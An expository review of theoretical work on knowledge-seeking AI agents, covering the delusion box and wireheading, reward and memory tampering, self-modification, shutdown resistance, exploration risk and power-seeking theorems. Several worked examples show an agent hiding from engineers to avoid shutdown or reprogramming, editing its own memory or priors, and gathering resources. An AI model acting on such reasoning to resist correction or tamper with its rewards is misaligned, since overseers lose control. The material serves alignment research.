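No fixed rule can give the entropy-seeking agents more utility than the real lamp does, because a rule cannot turn two possible colours into more than two. The random program triples the Shannon agent's utility and is also the Square agent's first choice, so both would load it without learning which hypothesis was true.

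Hibbard (2014) describes this limit on the 2011 result in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*. He states that a knowledge-seeker may prefer real observations if the box's programs cannot generate all observations at random with equal probability, and if the agent cannot already predict its environment. Orseau made a related concession to Muehlhauser, saying that one could well call an agent's addiction to a detuned television "self-delusion".

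The problem can't arise in Ring and Orseau's setting, because they assume a deterministic world. An ideal agent eventually learns to predict any static that the world's program produces, so only a world with true randomness could keep surprising it forever.

The KL agent gains nothing by deceiving its own senses, at least in this setting. The last column of the table follows from the data-processing inequality, a standard theorem of information theory that processing a signal cannot increase the information it carries about its source. The same conclusion holds over many steps, because an agent that looks directly at the inner environment could simulate any box program, random or not, and so know everything it would have learned through the box. Since the inner environment doesn't react to the program, the box brings no later advantage either. This argument extends Ring and Orseau's and applies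 to an agent that knows how the box works and plans perfectly. For such an agent the box is at best harmless, as when it only swaps two colours.

Orseau's explanation implies a further problem for an agent with limited computing power, which does not always know what it would introduce into its own senses. For example, an encryption program is completely deterministic, but a neural network can't predict its output, which would look like static to the network. A curiosity-driven agent rewarded for prediction error could therefore delude itself without any source of true randomness.

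### Can an agent without a reward signal wirehead?

In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013) replies that a reward-seeking agent that sets its observed reward to 1 is in the same position as the rat that pressed a bar to stimulate its own brain. Other agents have no reward signal, so none of them can match the rat exactly. But Hibbard considers the delusion box a natural way to extend the idea of wireheading to them, because it matches the rat so closely in the reward-seeking case. On that reading, a Shannon agent that floods its camera with random colours is wireheading, even though it doesn't alter the calculation of its utility.

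Hibbard's own remedy, in his earlier paper, is to define utility over the agent's model of the world instead of over its observations. His main example is a world with three hidden switches that follow a regular cycle, except that one of them has a 1 percent chance of going the wrong way at each step. The agent sees two switches and receives a utility of 1 whenever it correctly guesses the third. It can also overwrite its two readings with any values. Hibbard proves that it will not do so, because false readings would make it lose track of the switch it has to guess. It could guess from memory for a while, but after 69 steps the chance that the cycle has run without a deviation falls to one half.

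Hibbard's agent wants accurate observations because they help it achieve a further aim, whereas the KL agent seeks information for its own sake. Neither has a reason to observe once there is nothing left to learn. Hibbard acknowledges that in a deterministic world, an agent with an accurate model no longer needs observations and so does not value them. His approach also requires a designer to describe what the agent should care about before anyone knows what its model of the world will look like. A knowledge-seeker needs no such description, but for the same reason it can't be given a particular task, such as guessing switches.

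An agent that learns only to serve another goal can still have a reason to deceive its own senses. In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2016) consider an agent that tries to learn its designer's true goals from the rewards it receives. They show that, without further restrictions, this agent values every action exactly as a plain reward-seeker would, including rigging its reward sensor. It prefers some evidence over others, so it has a motive to produce the evidence it prefers.

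Their solution allows only actions for which the agent's forecast of its rewards agrees with its beliefs about the designer's goals. Suppose a chess program has no information about which positions count as wins, and gives each of the three possible rewards a probability of one third. If it rigged its sensor, it would expect the top reward with near certainty. That forecast disagrees with its beliefs, so the rule excludes the action. Everitt and Hutter illustrate the principle with a fridge. Deciding to look inside should not change anyone's belief that it contains milk, although seeing the milk should. Someone who holds a picture of milk in front of their eyes will see milk whether or not the fridge contains any.

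The KL agent gains as much from learning that the fridge is empty as from learning that it is full, provided it thought both equally likely, so it has no motive to bias evidence towards one conclusion. It still has a motive to increase the amount it appears to learn, but the box gives it no way to do so if it measures information correctly and remembers what it knew.

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish tampering with the function that calculates the reward from tampering with the information that goes into it. The delusion box is the second kind. They analyse both with diagrams in which arrows show what can influence what. An agent can have an instrumental goal to change something only if that thing lies on a path of arrows from the agent's actions to its reward. If an observation can affect the reward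 only through the agent's later actions, the agent's only reason to influence it is to make it more informative.

A knowledge-seeker doesn't meet this last condition, because its utility depends directly on its observations or on the beliefs that result. The diagram therefore can't rule out tampering, but it doesn't show that tampering will occur either. Everitt and colleagues explain that such diagrams can establish only the absence of an instrumental goal. By this analysis, the KL agent resists the box because of its particular formula for information gain, not because of how the agent's parts are connected.

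### Agents that can reach their own parts

*Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents* (Majha, Sarkar and Zagami, 2019) tested several kinds of tampering in the AIXIjs gridworlds. A partially embedded agent can affect some of its own parts as well as the outside world. The mazes were 7 to 20 tiles per side, with a dispenser that gave rewards and a blue tile that altered part of the agent. In one version, the blue tile replaced every reward with a number of about 10¹⁶. In another, it changed the reward function so that every situation earned the maximum. The other two versions acted on the senses. One gave the agent false observations of reward dispensers all around it, and the other gave it a new rule of perception that made every tile look like a dispenser.

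Agents with limited planning sometimes missed the opportunity, but they consistently went to the blue tile when Majha and colleagues let them plan far enough ahead. These agents all sought reward, so the experiments are consistent with Ring and Orseau's first statement but do not test the fourth. Aslanides tested knowledge-seekers with a noisy tile, but the tile was a source of real noise in the maze and gave them no control over their other observations.

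Majha and colleagues also describe two kinds of tampering that they did not simulate. An agent whose reward depends on its beliefs might overwrite a stored belief or replace the routine that updates its beliefs. Their example is a cleaning robot that gets more reward when it believes the room is tidy. Closing its eyes would not increase its reward, because that gives it no evidence that the room is tidy, but editing the memory address that holds the belief would. They note that the rules of probability appear to prevent such interference, but that it is unclear whether they do. The rules specify how an agent should respond to evidence, but they do not stop it from editing the memory where it stores the result.

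The delusion box leaves the agent's memory untouched. This omission matters more for the KL agent than for most designs, because its utility measures changes in its beliefs. Orseau told Muehlhauser that future systems would probably face a gigantic number of attempts to alter their code and memory, and that neither the systems nor their designers should treat code and memory as safely outside the world.

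### False memories

Orseau and Ring's *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* examines an environment that can rewrite an agent's record of its past. An agent of unlimited intelligence can detect some forgeries by working out what it would have done after each recorded observation. If the recorded action differs, the record is false. But the agent can't detect simple deletions this way. An environment can let the record grow by ten steps, delete the last five, change the final remaining observation and repeat. After 100 real steps, the agent has a consistent record of 50 and has lost memories ten times without noticing.

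A reliable clock would reveal the missing steps, so the forger would have to supply a false past of the right length. Orseau and Ring argue that an environment can do this indefinitely to reward-seeking and prediction-seeking agents. Both can settle into routines that a program can predict, so the environment can alternate between two false pasts that each fit the agent's behaviour.

A knowledge-seeker's record is harder to forge because no program can always predict the agent's next action. If one could, a world could exist that revealed a difference only after some other action, and the agent would never discover it. That would contradict the theorem that the agent eventually learns to act optimally. Orseau and Ring conclude that an environment can make only finitely many changes to the agent's record without producing an inconsistency. They note that they have not excluded forgeries that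 transform the true record by some systematic rule without predicting the agent.

A drive to learn thus gives an agent some protection from false memories planted by others, as long as it has a trustworthy clock. It gives less protection from false memories that the agent plants in itself, because a forger must predict what the agent would have done, and the agent can work that out by consulting its own policy.

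### Forgetting in order to learn again

Orseau and Ring's paper concerns changes that an environment makes, but the same question arises for an agent that chooses what to forget. One pull of the machine's lever A shows which of two equally likely hypotheses is true, so an agent with an intact memory can learn one bit from it. If the agent could also erase that result in one step, it could alternate between pulling and erasing, and record 50 bits of information gain in 100 steps while knowing no more at the end than at the beginning.

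The plan's appeal depends on how the designer calculates utility. If the program adds up the gain from each observation, measured against the agent's beliefs at that moment, the plan scores 50 bits. If utility is instead the drop in entropy and the program also counts the erasures, each act of forgetting cancels the bit gained by pulling the lever, so the total never exceeds one bit.

A carelessly written divergence measure would be worse than either if the program compared beliefs before and after every step, whatever caused the change. With lever C, erasing the result of one pull would return the agent to even odds and earn it 0.737 bits, more than the 0.531 bits it expected from the pull. With lever A, erasing the result would earn it an infinite amount, because the agent would restore a hypothesis it had given zero probability.

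An agent could gain even more information by changing its prior. If it already knows the truth about lever A, it could edit its belief in the true hypothesis down to one in a million and then pull the lever. The result would restore its certainty, a gain of about 20 bits. With one in a billion, it would gain about 30. But after the edit, the agent would be almost certain of the false hypothesis and would expect only about 0.00002 bits from the pull, so it might well do something else. To get the gain, it would have to ensure before the edit that it could not avoid the evidence.

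Ring and Orseau's own formula gives a different result. An empty record has a probability of 1, which gives the lowest possible utility, −1, so their agent has a reason to keep its memory. But if it could write to that memory, it could invent a history. Ten made-up readings with a probability of 1/8 each have a combined probability of about one in a billion, which brings the utility almost to its maximum of 0. As Orseau says, the agent would know what it was about to write, but that wouldn't affect a utility calculated only from the record.

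All these schemes work only if the agent values the future record or the future calculation. An agent that applied its present utility function to what it expected to actually happen would see that the invented readings never occurred and that the forgotten bit was not new. Published results on self-modification support this approach. Hibbard proved that, under some usual assumptions, agents would decline to change their utility functions if given the chance. Everitt and colleagues examine a similar design for reward functions. Neither result is about memory or priors, so applying them to a knowledge-seeking agent that can forget requires a further argument that the agent can reliably tell learning something new from relearning something it forgot.

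The answer also depends on whether the agent considers changes to itself when it plans. Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, distinguish agents that predict how their own policies might change from agents that assume they will always follow their current policy. The second type would not see what it could gain by altering itself, but it would also fail to guard against damage.

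### An agent for general intelligence?

Ring and Orseau concluded that the knowledge-seeker "may be best suited to implement an Artificial General Intelligence". It was the only agent they compared that avoided constant use of the box, and in their view it still behaved as designed when its environment could alter its code. They also pointed out that an agent in the real world has many ways to deceive itself. Their case is stronger for the later KL agent than for the one they analysed, because the KL agent also resists random noise.

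Behaving as designed is a modest standard for a knowledge-seeking agent, because it isn't designed to do any particular task. Hibbard objected that knowledge-seekers have very specialised utility functions, whereas people will want agents for many purposes and need a way to keep all of them from deluding themselves. In his 2014 book he added that a knowledge-seeker may still take harmful actions as a means to its end. An accurate view of the world would make it better at choosing such actions.

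## Does a knowledge-seeking agent protect itself, or does exploring destroy it?

The delusion box alters what an agent observes but not the agent itself. In the second half of their 2011 paper, Ring and Orseau remove that protection by moving the agent's program into the inner environment, where the world can read and overwrite it. An outside computer of unlimited speed runs whatever program is there. Each action now has three parts: a program for the delusion box, an ordinary action, and a proposed text for the agent's own next program. The world responds with an observation and the program that will actually run next.

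Here, an agent dies exactly when the world replaces its program with one that no longer pursues the agent's utility, even if the computer keeps running and observations keep arriving.

### Agents that come to want only survival

Ring and Orseau define a survival agent for comparison. It receives a utility of 1 at every step on which its program is identical to the original, and 0 otherwise. It learns about its world only as far as this helps it avoid danger, and according to their Statement 5, it will stop exploring altogether in some environments. In their example, action 1 leaves the program alone, while action 0 deletes it for one step and then restores it. Once the agent considers this world likely enough, it never chooses action 0 again. If action 0 later became harmless, or even useful for staying alive, the agent would not find out.

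Statement 6 concerns the reward-seeking agent, which can use a delusion box to give itself a reward of 1 at every step for as long as its own program is in charge. Ring and Orseau consider a special case in which the world can replace that program only with a "simpleton" that always acts the same way and sets the box to show zero. The agent's reward is then 1 whenever its program is intact and 0 otherwise, which is exactly the survival agent's utility. Whatever the rewards were meant to encourage no longer affects its choices. The agent can still watch for threats, because it fakes only the reward.

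Strictly, the equivalence holds only in this special case and only for an agent that already knows its true environment. Ring and Orseau expect a learning agent to behave similarly and to become identical in the limit. The prediction-seeking agent also comes to resemble the survival agent, but using the box blinds it to approaching danger. The goal-seeking agent might first look for a safe state in which to use the box. Ring and Orseau suggest it could reach one by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating.

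The knowledge-seeker has no such endless supply of utility to protect. Ring and Orseau argue in Statement 7 that it cannot be reduced to a survival agent, using a simpler agent that receives 1 for every observation it failed to predict. If an agent whose program has been replaced sees only a predictable zero, the simpler agent can be surprised only while its program is intact. But it can also keep its program intact without being surprised, so its utility differs from the survival agent's. Ring and Orseau add that the knowledge-seeker "must still prevent the environment from modifying it", since otherwise it could not keep choosing its actions intelligently. They write that the threat of death makes it "somewhat more timorous".

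Their argument establishes that the two agents have different aims, but not how often they would behave differently. In a dangerous world with plenty to learn, they might act alike for a long time. In a safe, empty room, the survival agent would stay while the knowledge-seeker would try to leave.

### Shutdown and correction

In this framework, engineers who switch an agent off or rewrite it are part of the environment, so the same reasoning applies to them. Which changes the agent would resist depends on how it values a future in which a different program is running. Ring and Orseau's formula applies the original utility function to the observations that the later program would collect. A knowledge-seeker therefore values how much the later program would find out, measured against the agent's present beliefs, and places no value on keeping its own code unchanged.

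Suppose a knowledge-seeker expects to learn 20 bits within its horizon, and engineers are considering three changes to it. If they shut it down permanently, it would lose all 20 bits. If they replaced its program with one that sorts parcels, it might still learn 5 bits, a loss of 15. If they replaced its program with a faster explorer, it would learn 25 bits, so the agent would prefer that change. The survival agent would resist all three changes equally, because each ends its original program.

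If the knowledge-seeker could escape the engineers by hiding, but would lose 2 bits because of the time this took, it would hide to avoid the shutdown or the parcel-sorting program, but it would accept a short pause. When each step of delay multiplies the value of later learning by 0.99, the agent loses about 1.9 of its 20 bits in a ten-step pause, slightly less than it would lose by hiding.

This pattern is awkward for designers, because people usually correct an agent to make it do something more useful to them than exploring. The agent expects to learn less after such a correction, so it has a reason to prevent it. That motive weakens as the agent runs out of things to learn, and an agent that expects to learn nothing more within its horizon loses nothing by being switched off. An agent that ignores possible changes to itself when it plans has no such motive.

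### Why an optimal explorer must try everything

A motive to survive does little for an agent that must take fatal risks to learn. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) proved a theorem about reward-seeking agents that are strongly asymptotically optimal in every computable environment. Under one assumption about the true world, any given event will, with probability 1, either happen to such an agent or become inaccessible to it. The paper's title refers to one such event, the agent's destruction. In *On the Foundations of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Catt (2022) writes more bluntly of such an agent that "essentially it will die".

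The assumption, called No Heaven, is that no sequence of actions in the true world makes the agent's value approach 1. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so a value approaching 1 would mean nearly maximal rewards forever. The agent can still receive occasional rewards of 1, even infinitely many of them. An agent that had found a heaven could safely stop exploring, since nothing could be better.

The proof first shows that the agent must try everything infinitely often. Suppose it has pressed a button seven times and nothing has happened. A second world could match the real one in every detail until the eighth press, which brings a reward of 1 at every step from then on. If the real world is computable, the second is too, because it needs only an added counter and a rule for the eighth press, and so the agent's guarantee covers it.

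If the agent never pressed the button again, it would see the same things in both worlds and earn the same rewards. By the No Heaven assumption, those rewards stay short of the maximum. But in the imagined world a single press would have brought the maximum, so the agent's shortfall there would never shrink to zero, which contradicts the guarantee. The agent must therefore press an eighth time. The same argument applies to every later press. It also applies to longer routines, if a program could carry them out and the situation in which they start keeps recurring.

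Some of those routines are dangerous. If one of them has at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying the agent each time, the agent has at most about a 37 percent chance of surviving 1,000 attempts and at most about a 0.005 percent chance of surviving 10,000. With infinitely many attempts, the probability of survival is zero.

The only exception is when the opportunity disappears. An event becomes inaccessible when, after some time, no recognisable situation recurs in which a routine of fixed length would cause the event with at least some fixed probability. When the event is the agent's own destruction, Cohen and colleagues call the agent incapacitated, because a person or an autopilot that couldn't destroy itself would have lost a great deal of ordinary ability. Their example is the pen, which mental hospitals know a patient can use for self-destruction. They admit that "incapacitated" would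 be an odd word for a chess program, which never had the means to destroy itself.

The technical condition is broader than the word suggests. An agent locked in a bare cell meets it, but so might one that kept copying itself, so that no routine of fixed length could delete every copy. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that destruction could become inaccessible for "esoteric reasons" that involve no real loss of ability. They deliberately leave "destroyed" undefined because the theorem holds for any event. It could mean that all later rewards are zero, or that the agent's actions no longer affect what it observes.

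For weakly asymptotically optimal agents, the conclusion is slightly milder. Opportunities for destruction may keep arising, but the fraction of time in which they arise must shrink toward zero.

### Could the agent simply stop exploring?

The theorem doesn't specify when the agent will be destroyed, and it depends on the demanding guarantee that the agent does well in every computable world. Such an agent has to allow for worlds whose laws change tomorrow. In *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, an online discussion of the paper, a reader objected that people know the laws of physics will not change tomorrow and so don't need such exhaustive exploration. The paper's co-author agreed that one could be pretty sure of this, but replied that more realistic kinds of uncertainty still force a choice between giving up knowledge and risking destruction.

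AIXI is not asymptotically optimal, and it can make that choice by giving up knowledge. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that has two actions. The first always gives a reward of 0.5. The second gives nothing until an unknown moment, after which it always gives 1. The agent initially believes there is a 50 percent chance that this moment never comes. Trying the second action once at the start raises the value of its plan from 0.5 to 0.5875. If it tries at step 100 and gets nothing, it becomes 99 percent sure that the second action will never give a reward. Another attempt is then worth at most about 0.455, less than the 0.5 from the first action, so the agent stops exploring.

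Cohen and colleagues find this behaviour reasonable, given what happens to agents that carry on. But it doesn't guarantee safety. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) point out in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* that AIXI's prior determines whether it avoids traps or walks into them.

A KL agent in the same situation would keep trying the second action. It would learn nothing from the first action, because the result is already certain. Just after the failure at step 100, it would still expect to gain about 0.0014 bits from the second action, and it would not weigh any lost reward against that gain. After each further failure, it would still have a little to learn from the next attempt. The second action is harmless in this example, but the agent would have the same preference if the action were harmful.

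### How many bits is survival worth?

Orseau et al. proved that the KL agent avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps. This seems to contradict the idea that exploring will destroy it. An example shows when the agent avoids a danger it fully understands and when it accepts one.

A robot has a shelf of books, and each page takes one step to read and is worth 1 bit. It can also open a hatch, but only once. Behind the hatch is one of 16 equally likely symbols, worth 4 bits. Immediately after the robot reads the symbol, there is a 10 percent chance that a device goes off and destroys the robot. The robot knows these odds, so it learns nothing from whether the device goes off.

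Suppose the shelf is endless, and each step of delay multiplies the value of information by γ. Reading forever is worth 1/(1 − γ). Opening the hatch first is worth 4 bits now, plus a 90 percent chance of reading from the next step on.

| Factor γ | Open the hatch first (bits) | Only read (bits) | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 12.1 | 10 | Hatch |
| 0.95 | 21.1 | 20 | Hatch |
| 0.99 | 93.1 | 100 | Books |
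| 0.999 | 903.1 | 1,000 | Books |

The choice changes at a discount factor of about 0.968, an effective horizon of 31 steps. A robot with a shorter horizon takes the risk for a quick gain because it gives little weight to what it could lose later, while one with a longer horizon stays with the books.

A robot that counts every bit equally up to a known last step reads until that step. It opens the hatch on the last step, when it has no later bits to lose by being destroyed. If it instead always plans the same number of steps ahead, it keeps intending to open the hatch later and may never do so.

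The robot's patience protects it only while it has books left to read. With a finite shelf and a factor of 0.99, its best plan is to read every page and then open the hatch. Once it has finished reading, it would open the hatch even if the device were certain to go off, because it values 4 bits followed by destruction more than an eternity with nothing to learn. A survival agent would never open the hatch. This is the practical difference behind Statement 7, and it can hurt the knowledge-seeker's chances of survival as well as help them.

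The trap theorem also doesn't protect the robot from a danger it has misjudged. Suppose the robot believes that a new lever has a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying it and will otherwise light a lamp in one of eight equally likely colours. Pulling the lever is worth slightly more than 3 bits. If the robot expects another 100 bits from the rest of its life, the danger reduces that by only 0.1 bits on average, so it pulls the lever. In reality, the lever may be fatal every time. Even if the robot's estimate is correct, it would probably not survive 1,000 such levers.

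So the two results are compatible. The KL agent avoids a known trap as long as it expects to learn more elsewhere, but it can identify some traps only by falling into them.

### Does the theorem apply to agents that seek information?

The theorem does not apply to a KL agent as it stands, because the agent ignores reward and so has no guarantee of approaching the best possible reward. Replacing rewards with bits of information in the proof does not work either. The proof requires an imagined world in which the next press brings the maximum at every step forever, and an agent whose prior has finite entropy can't imagine such a world because it can't expect to gain information at a fixed rate forever.

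The limit on what such an agent can learn leads to a similar conclusion. Suppose a KL agent starts with 100 bits of uncertainty and again finishes each plan before it makes the next. Suppose also that, while a hatch remains available and the effect of opening it is uncertain, some plan that includes opening it is expected to yield at least 0.01 bits. The agent carries out whichever plan is expected to yield the most, so every plan it chooses during that time is expected to yield at least 0.01 bits. Since it starts with only 100 bits of uncertainty, it can choose at most about 10,000 such plans on average. Eventually it must open the hatch, lose the opportunity, or learn from other evidence what opening it would do.

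The theorem about reward does not allow for that last possibility, because in it the agent has to try again no matter how much other evidence it has. The possibility does fit Orseau et al.'s proof that the KL agent learns to predict the consequences of actions it does not take. For example, an agent that has dropped enough stones from a cliff may not need to jump to learn what would happen.

But evidence of this kind seldom removes all doubt. Cohen and colleagues mention that one of them wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tested it, but it bothered him that he could not settle the question. If he had given flight one chance in a million, he could have expected to learn about 0.00002 bits by jumping. A KL agent would ignore so small a gain if it had a library nearby, but would jump if it had nothing better to learn.

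The outcome is less certain with a Solomonoff-type prior, because the prior's entropy is infinite and the limit of 10,000 plans no longer applies. An agent with this prior might postpone the fatal test indefinitely because it always expects to learn something safely elsewhere. Nobody appears to have proved whether it would.

The theorem does apply to two agents that seek reward but explore for information. BayesExp explores whenever the information it expects to gain exceeds a threshold that gradually falls. Inq is more likely to explore the more it expects to learn. When they explore, both follow the policy of a KL agent. BayesExp is weakly asymptotically optimal, and Inq is strongly asymptotically optimal with the usual kinds of discounting. According to Cohen and colleagues, this exploration gets the agents destroyed or incapacitated even in worlds where a heaven exists. Both agents seek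 reward most of the time and explore less often as they learn. A pure KL agent never stops looking for information, so it has less reason than they do to avoid investigating something dangerous.

### What experiments add

The curious game-playing agents that learned to avoid dying support only the first half of this picture, because they died many times before they learned it. Cohen and colleagues criticise much of reinforcement learning for assuming that an agent can get from any situation to any other, so that every mistake is reversible. A game that restarts after each death satisfies this assumption. It can show that an agent avoids a death it has learned to predict, but not how the agent would treat a fatal action it had never tried. Some of these agents habitually played with dangerous objects, which could have ended their learning if they had had only one life.

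Cohen and colleagues tested agents in a 10-by-10 gridworld with permanent traps. Each tile had a 20 percent chance of containing a trap and the same chance of containing a dispenser of positive rewards. An agent that entered a trap received a reward of −30 at every step from then on. The agents did not know at the start where the traps and dispensers were. BayesExp, Inq and an agent that acts on randomly sampled hypotheses all explored until they fell into traps. Over 20 runs, an agent that left its exploration to a trap-avoiding mentor did better than any of them.

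The experiment's design made this outcome likely, because the agents could learn what a tile contained only by stepping on it. They also planned only six steps ahead, so most of the harm from a permanent trap came after the steps they considered. The experiment shows how exploration destroys an agent in a world with hidden traps, but not how common such worlds are.

What an agent maximises also affects how sharply survival conflicts with exploration. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) compares two simulated agents in a grid with two food sources. One uses active inference, which means it seeks preferred outcomes and tries to reduce uncertainty. As the researchers increased its precision parameter, this agent lived longer but settled beside a single food source, and the entropy of the places it visited fell from 2.7 to 0.7 nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits).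 The other agent follows the maximum occupancy principle, which favours keeping future actions and situations varied. At a setting where both agents lived about equally long, it travelled between the food sources 13.3 times per thousand steps, compared with 3.8 for the active inference agent.

For the second agent, staying alive and moving around served the same aim, because a dead agent has no varied future. But seeking variety is closer to seeking entropy than to seeking information gain. An entropy-seeking agent could keep moving around a familiar grid forever, whereas a KL agent that had learned the grid would have no reason to keep itself fed.

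Ebtekar and Cohen conclude that in fully general environments, no agent can guarantee its safety on its own. Their agent leaves it to trusted mentors to start any exploration. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) also has the agent ask a mentor for help in unfamiliar situations, and proves that under certain assumptions it needs to ask less and less often. Both agents pursue a reward and treat unfamiliarity as a warning, whereas a knowledge-seeking agent is drawn most to unfamiliar situations.

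## Would a knowledge-seeking agent gather resources and power?

In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that most highly capable systems would have reasons to improve themselves, preserve their goals and acquire resources, as well as to survive. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed this into the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that certain goals help with so many final aims that many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. *Institutional AI* (2026) gives the example of an agent whose only aim is to calculate digits of π. It would have a reason to acquire unlimited physical resources, because more computers can produce more digits.

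Learning seems to be another aim that more resources help with, since better telescopes reveal more stars. But unlike computing the digits of π, which never ends, learning can stop because the agent has nothing left to learn.

### A model of resource-gathering

In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) turned Omohundro's argument into a mathematical model. Their universe consists of separate regions, and at each step the agent divides its resources among them. The actions it can take in a region depend on the resources it spends there, and those actions can use up or produce resources. The agent's utility is the sum of the values it gives to each region's final state.

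Suppose the agent does not care what happens in one of the regions. Extra resources only add to the plans it can carry out, so they cannot make its best plan worse. Benson-Tilsen and Soares define a "cheap lunch" as a series of actions that produces new resources and replaces any it uses, as solar panels generate enough energy to replace what went into making them. If the agent can take a cheap lunch in the region without disturbing an optimal plan, then at least one optimal plan takes resources from there. If the agent could also achieve a better result elsewhere with those resources than without them, every optimal plan takes them. The same holds if the agent cares about the region but would gain more elsewhere from its resources than it could lose there. For example, if the region's state can change the agent's utility by at most 5, and resources from there would add 8 elsewhere, the agent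 takes them.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate this with a "Bit Universe", in which each region is a string of zeros and ones. Burning a bit gives the agent one unit of energy but makes the bit permanently useless. Changing a zero to a one uses one unit. The agent wants as many ones as possible in the regions it cares about. As long as there are enough zeros to change elsewhere, it burns every bit, or all but one, in any region it doesn't care about.

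A knowledge-seeker does not fit this model directly, because the agent in the model already knows how every region will respond to its actions and so has nothing to learn. But the central step of the argument still applies, because a knowledge-seeker also chooses the best of its available plans, and adding more plans can't make the best one worse.

To adapt the Bit Universe to a knowledge-seeking agent, suppose it contains ten bits that the agent has not read, and reading one uses a unit of energy. Burning a bit still gives a unit but destroys its contents. If the agent starts with one unit, it can read a bit, burn it, and use the energy to read the next. It learns all ten bits and burns nine of them. If it burned a bit before reading it, it would learn only nine. The agent thus has a reason to study things before it uses them up, but no reason to keep them afterwards unless they might still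 help it learn.

### What a learner could use

Hibbard applies Omohundro's argument to learning in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*. An agent can learn more by adding sensors, such as cameras, and making them sharper. He expects scientific discovery to be an instrumental goal for such agents. At first, their ability to observe and act would be limited mainly by what they know, but later by the available energy and other physical resources.

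A faster instrument helps an agent that is short of time. If the agent has little left to learn from the places it can reach, access to new ones helps. A sharper sensor reduces noise, so each reading gives more information. Energy can help with all of these because sensors and vehicles need it.

Computing power is useful only to agents whose computing is limited. An ideal knowledge-seeker already knows every digit of π, because the digits follow from a definition, so calculating them would give it no information. A real machine cannot work out everything that follows from what it knows. Benson-Tilsen and Soares suggest that a version of their model for agents with limited computing could reveal further instrumental goals, including gaining computing power and learning logical truths that are hard to compute.

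### When is an instrument worth building?

Suppose an agent has 100 steps left and can read 1 bit of new information per step. It can also spend 20 steps building an instrument that reads 5 bits per step. If at least 400 unknown bits are in reach, an agent that builds the instrument first can read 400 bits in the remaining 80 steps, compared with 100 bits if it never builds it. But if only 60 unknown bits are in reach, the agent can read them all without the instrument, so building it adds nothing to the total.

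The table shows how the choice depends on the number of unknown bits and the discount factor. The first number in each cell is the value of reading without the instrument, and the second is the value of building it first.

| Unknown bits in reach | No discounting | Factor 0.99 | Factor 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 / 40 | 33.1 / 31.6 | 9.9 / 3.5 |
| 60 | 60 / 60 | 45.3 / 46.5 | 10.0 / 4.4 |
| 100 | 100 / 100 | 63.4 / 74.5 | 10.0 / 5.3 |
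| 400 | 100 / 400 | 63.4 / 225.9 | 10.0 / 6.1 |

Without discounting, the instrument is worth building only if there are more than 100 unknown bits. With a discount factor of 0.99, building it is slightly better than not building it at 60 bits, because the agent finishes at step 32 instead of step 60. With a factor of 0.9, the agent never builds it, however much there is to learn. The agent will give up 20 steps of reading for a faster rate later only if the factor is above about 0.923.

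The incentive also disappears near the end of the agent's life. With 25 steps left and no discounting, the agent can read 25 bits whether or not it builds the instrument. The agent would therefore not build the instrument with fewer steps left, even if the supply of unknowns were endless.

The agent's choice depends on how much it thinks there is to learn, not how much there really is. Suppose it believes there is an 80 percent chance that only 60 bits are within reach and a 20 percent chance that at least 400 are. If it doesn't discount future information, it expects to learn 128 bits by building the instrument and only 68 by reading without it, so it builds the instrument, although it probably won't need it. A Solomonoff-type prior has infinite uncertainty, so an agent with one may never be confident that it has learned nearly everything.

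Gaining access to more information can help the agent even when reading faster would not. If the agent can reach only 60 bits on a shelf, but can spend 20 steps building a ladder to another 500, the ladder raises its total from 60 to 80 bits. If it builds both the ladder and the faster instrument, it has 60 steps left and reads 300 bits. The instrument is useless when the agent can reach only 60 bits, but becomes useful once it has the ladder.

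A Shannon agent has no such stopping point. It would build an instrument that displayed 5 random bits per step instead of 1, even if it had nothing left to learn.

### Turner's theorem about power

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, approach the question without assuming any particular aim. Their agent moves among a finite number of states that it can observe completely, and each state has a fixed reward. They define the power of a state as the average, over many possible reward functions, of the best value an agent could achieve from there:

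POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · average over R of [V*(s) − R(s)]

where R is a reward function, V*(s) the value of acting optimally from state s, and γ the discount factor. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent has no control over the reward of the state it is already in. The fraction at the front turns a sum over future steps into an average per step.

Suppose the reward of each state is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that has been switched off stays in one state forever, so its power is the average of one random number, 1/2. An agent that can choose between two states to stay in has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two random numbers. With nine states to choose from, its power is 9/10.

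Turner and colleagues define what "most" reward functions favour by taking any reward function and shuffling its rewards among the states. Suppose an agent can end up in room A, in room B or switched off, and the rewards are 3, 2 and 1 in some order. Being switched off has the highest reward in two of the six possible orders. In the other four, an agent that maximises its average reward per step avoids being switched off. With a thousand rooms, only 1 in 1,001 of the possible orders would favour being switched off.

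The theorem generalises this to forks after which the agent cannot return. If the set of end states on one side contains a copy of the set on the other side, then going towards the larger set is optimal for at least half of the shuffled versions of any reward function. In Pac-Man, for example, a player that dies immediately reaches one "game over" screen, whereas one that stays alive can still reach thousands of other outcomes. Staying alive is therefore optimal for most reward functions, even though most of them have nothing to do with the usual score. This version of the theorem applies to agents that maximise their average reward over an endless future. Another version holds for every discount factor but requires a closer match between the two sides of the fork.

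The theorem does not establish that agents gather resources, which Turner and colleagues only conjecture for agents that give the distant future nearly full weight. They also describe an environment in which gaining power is a detour for most reward functions, so an optimal agent doesn't always take the more powerful position.

### Is information gain the right kind of reward?

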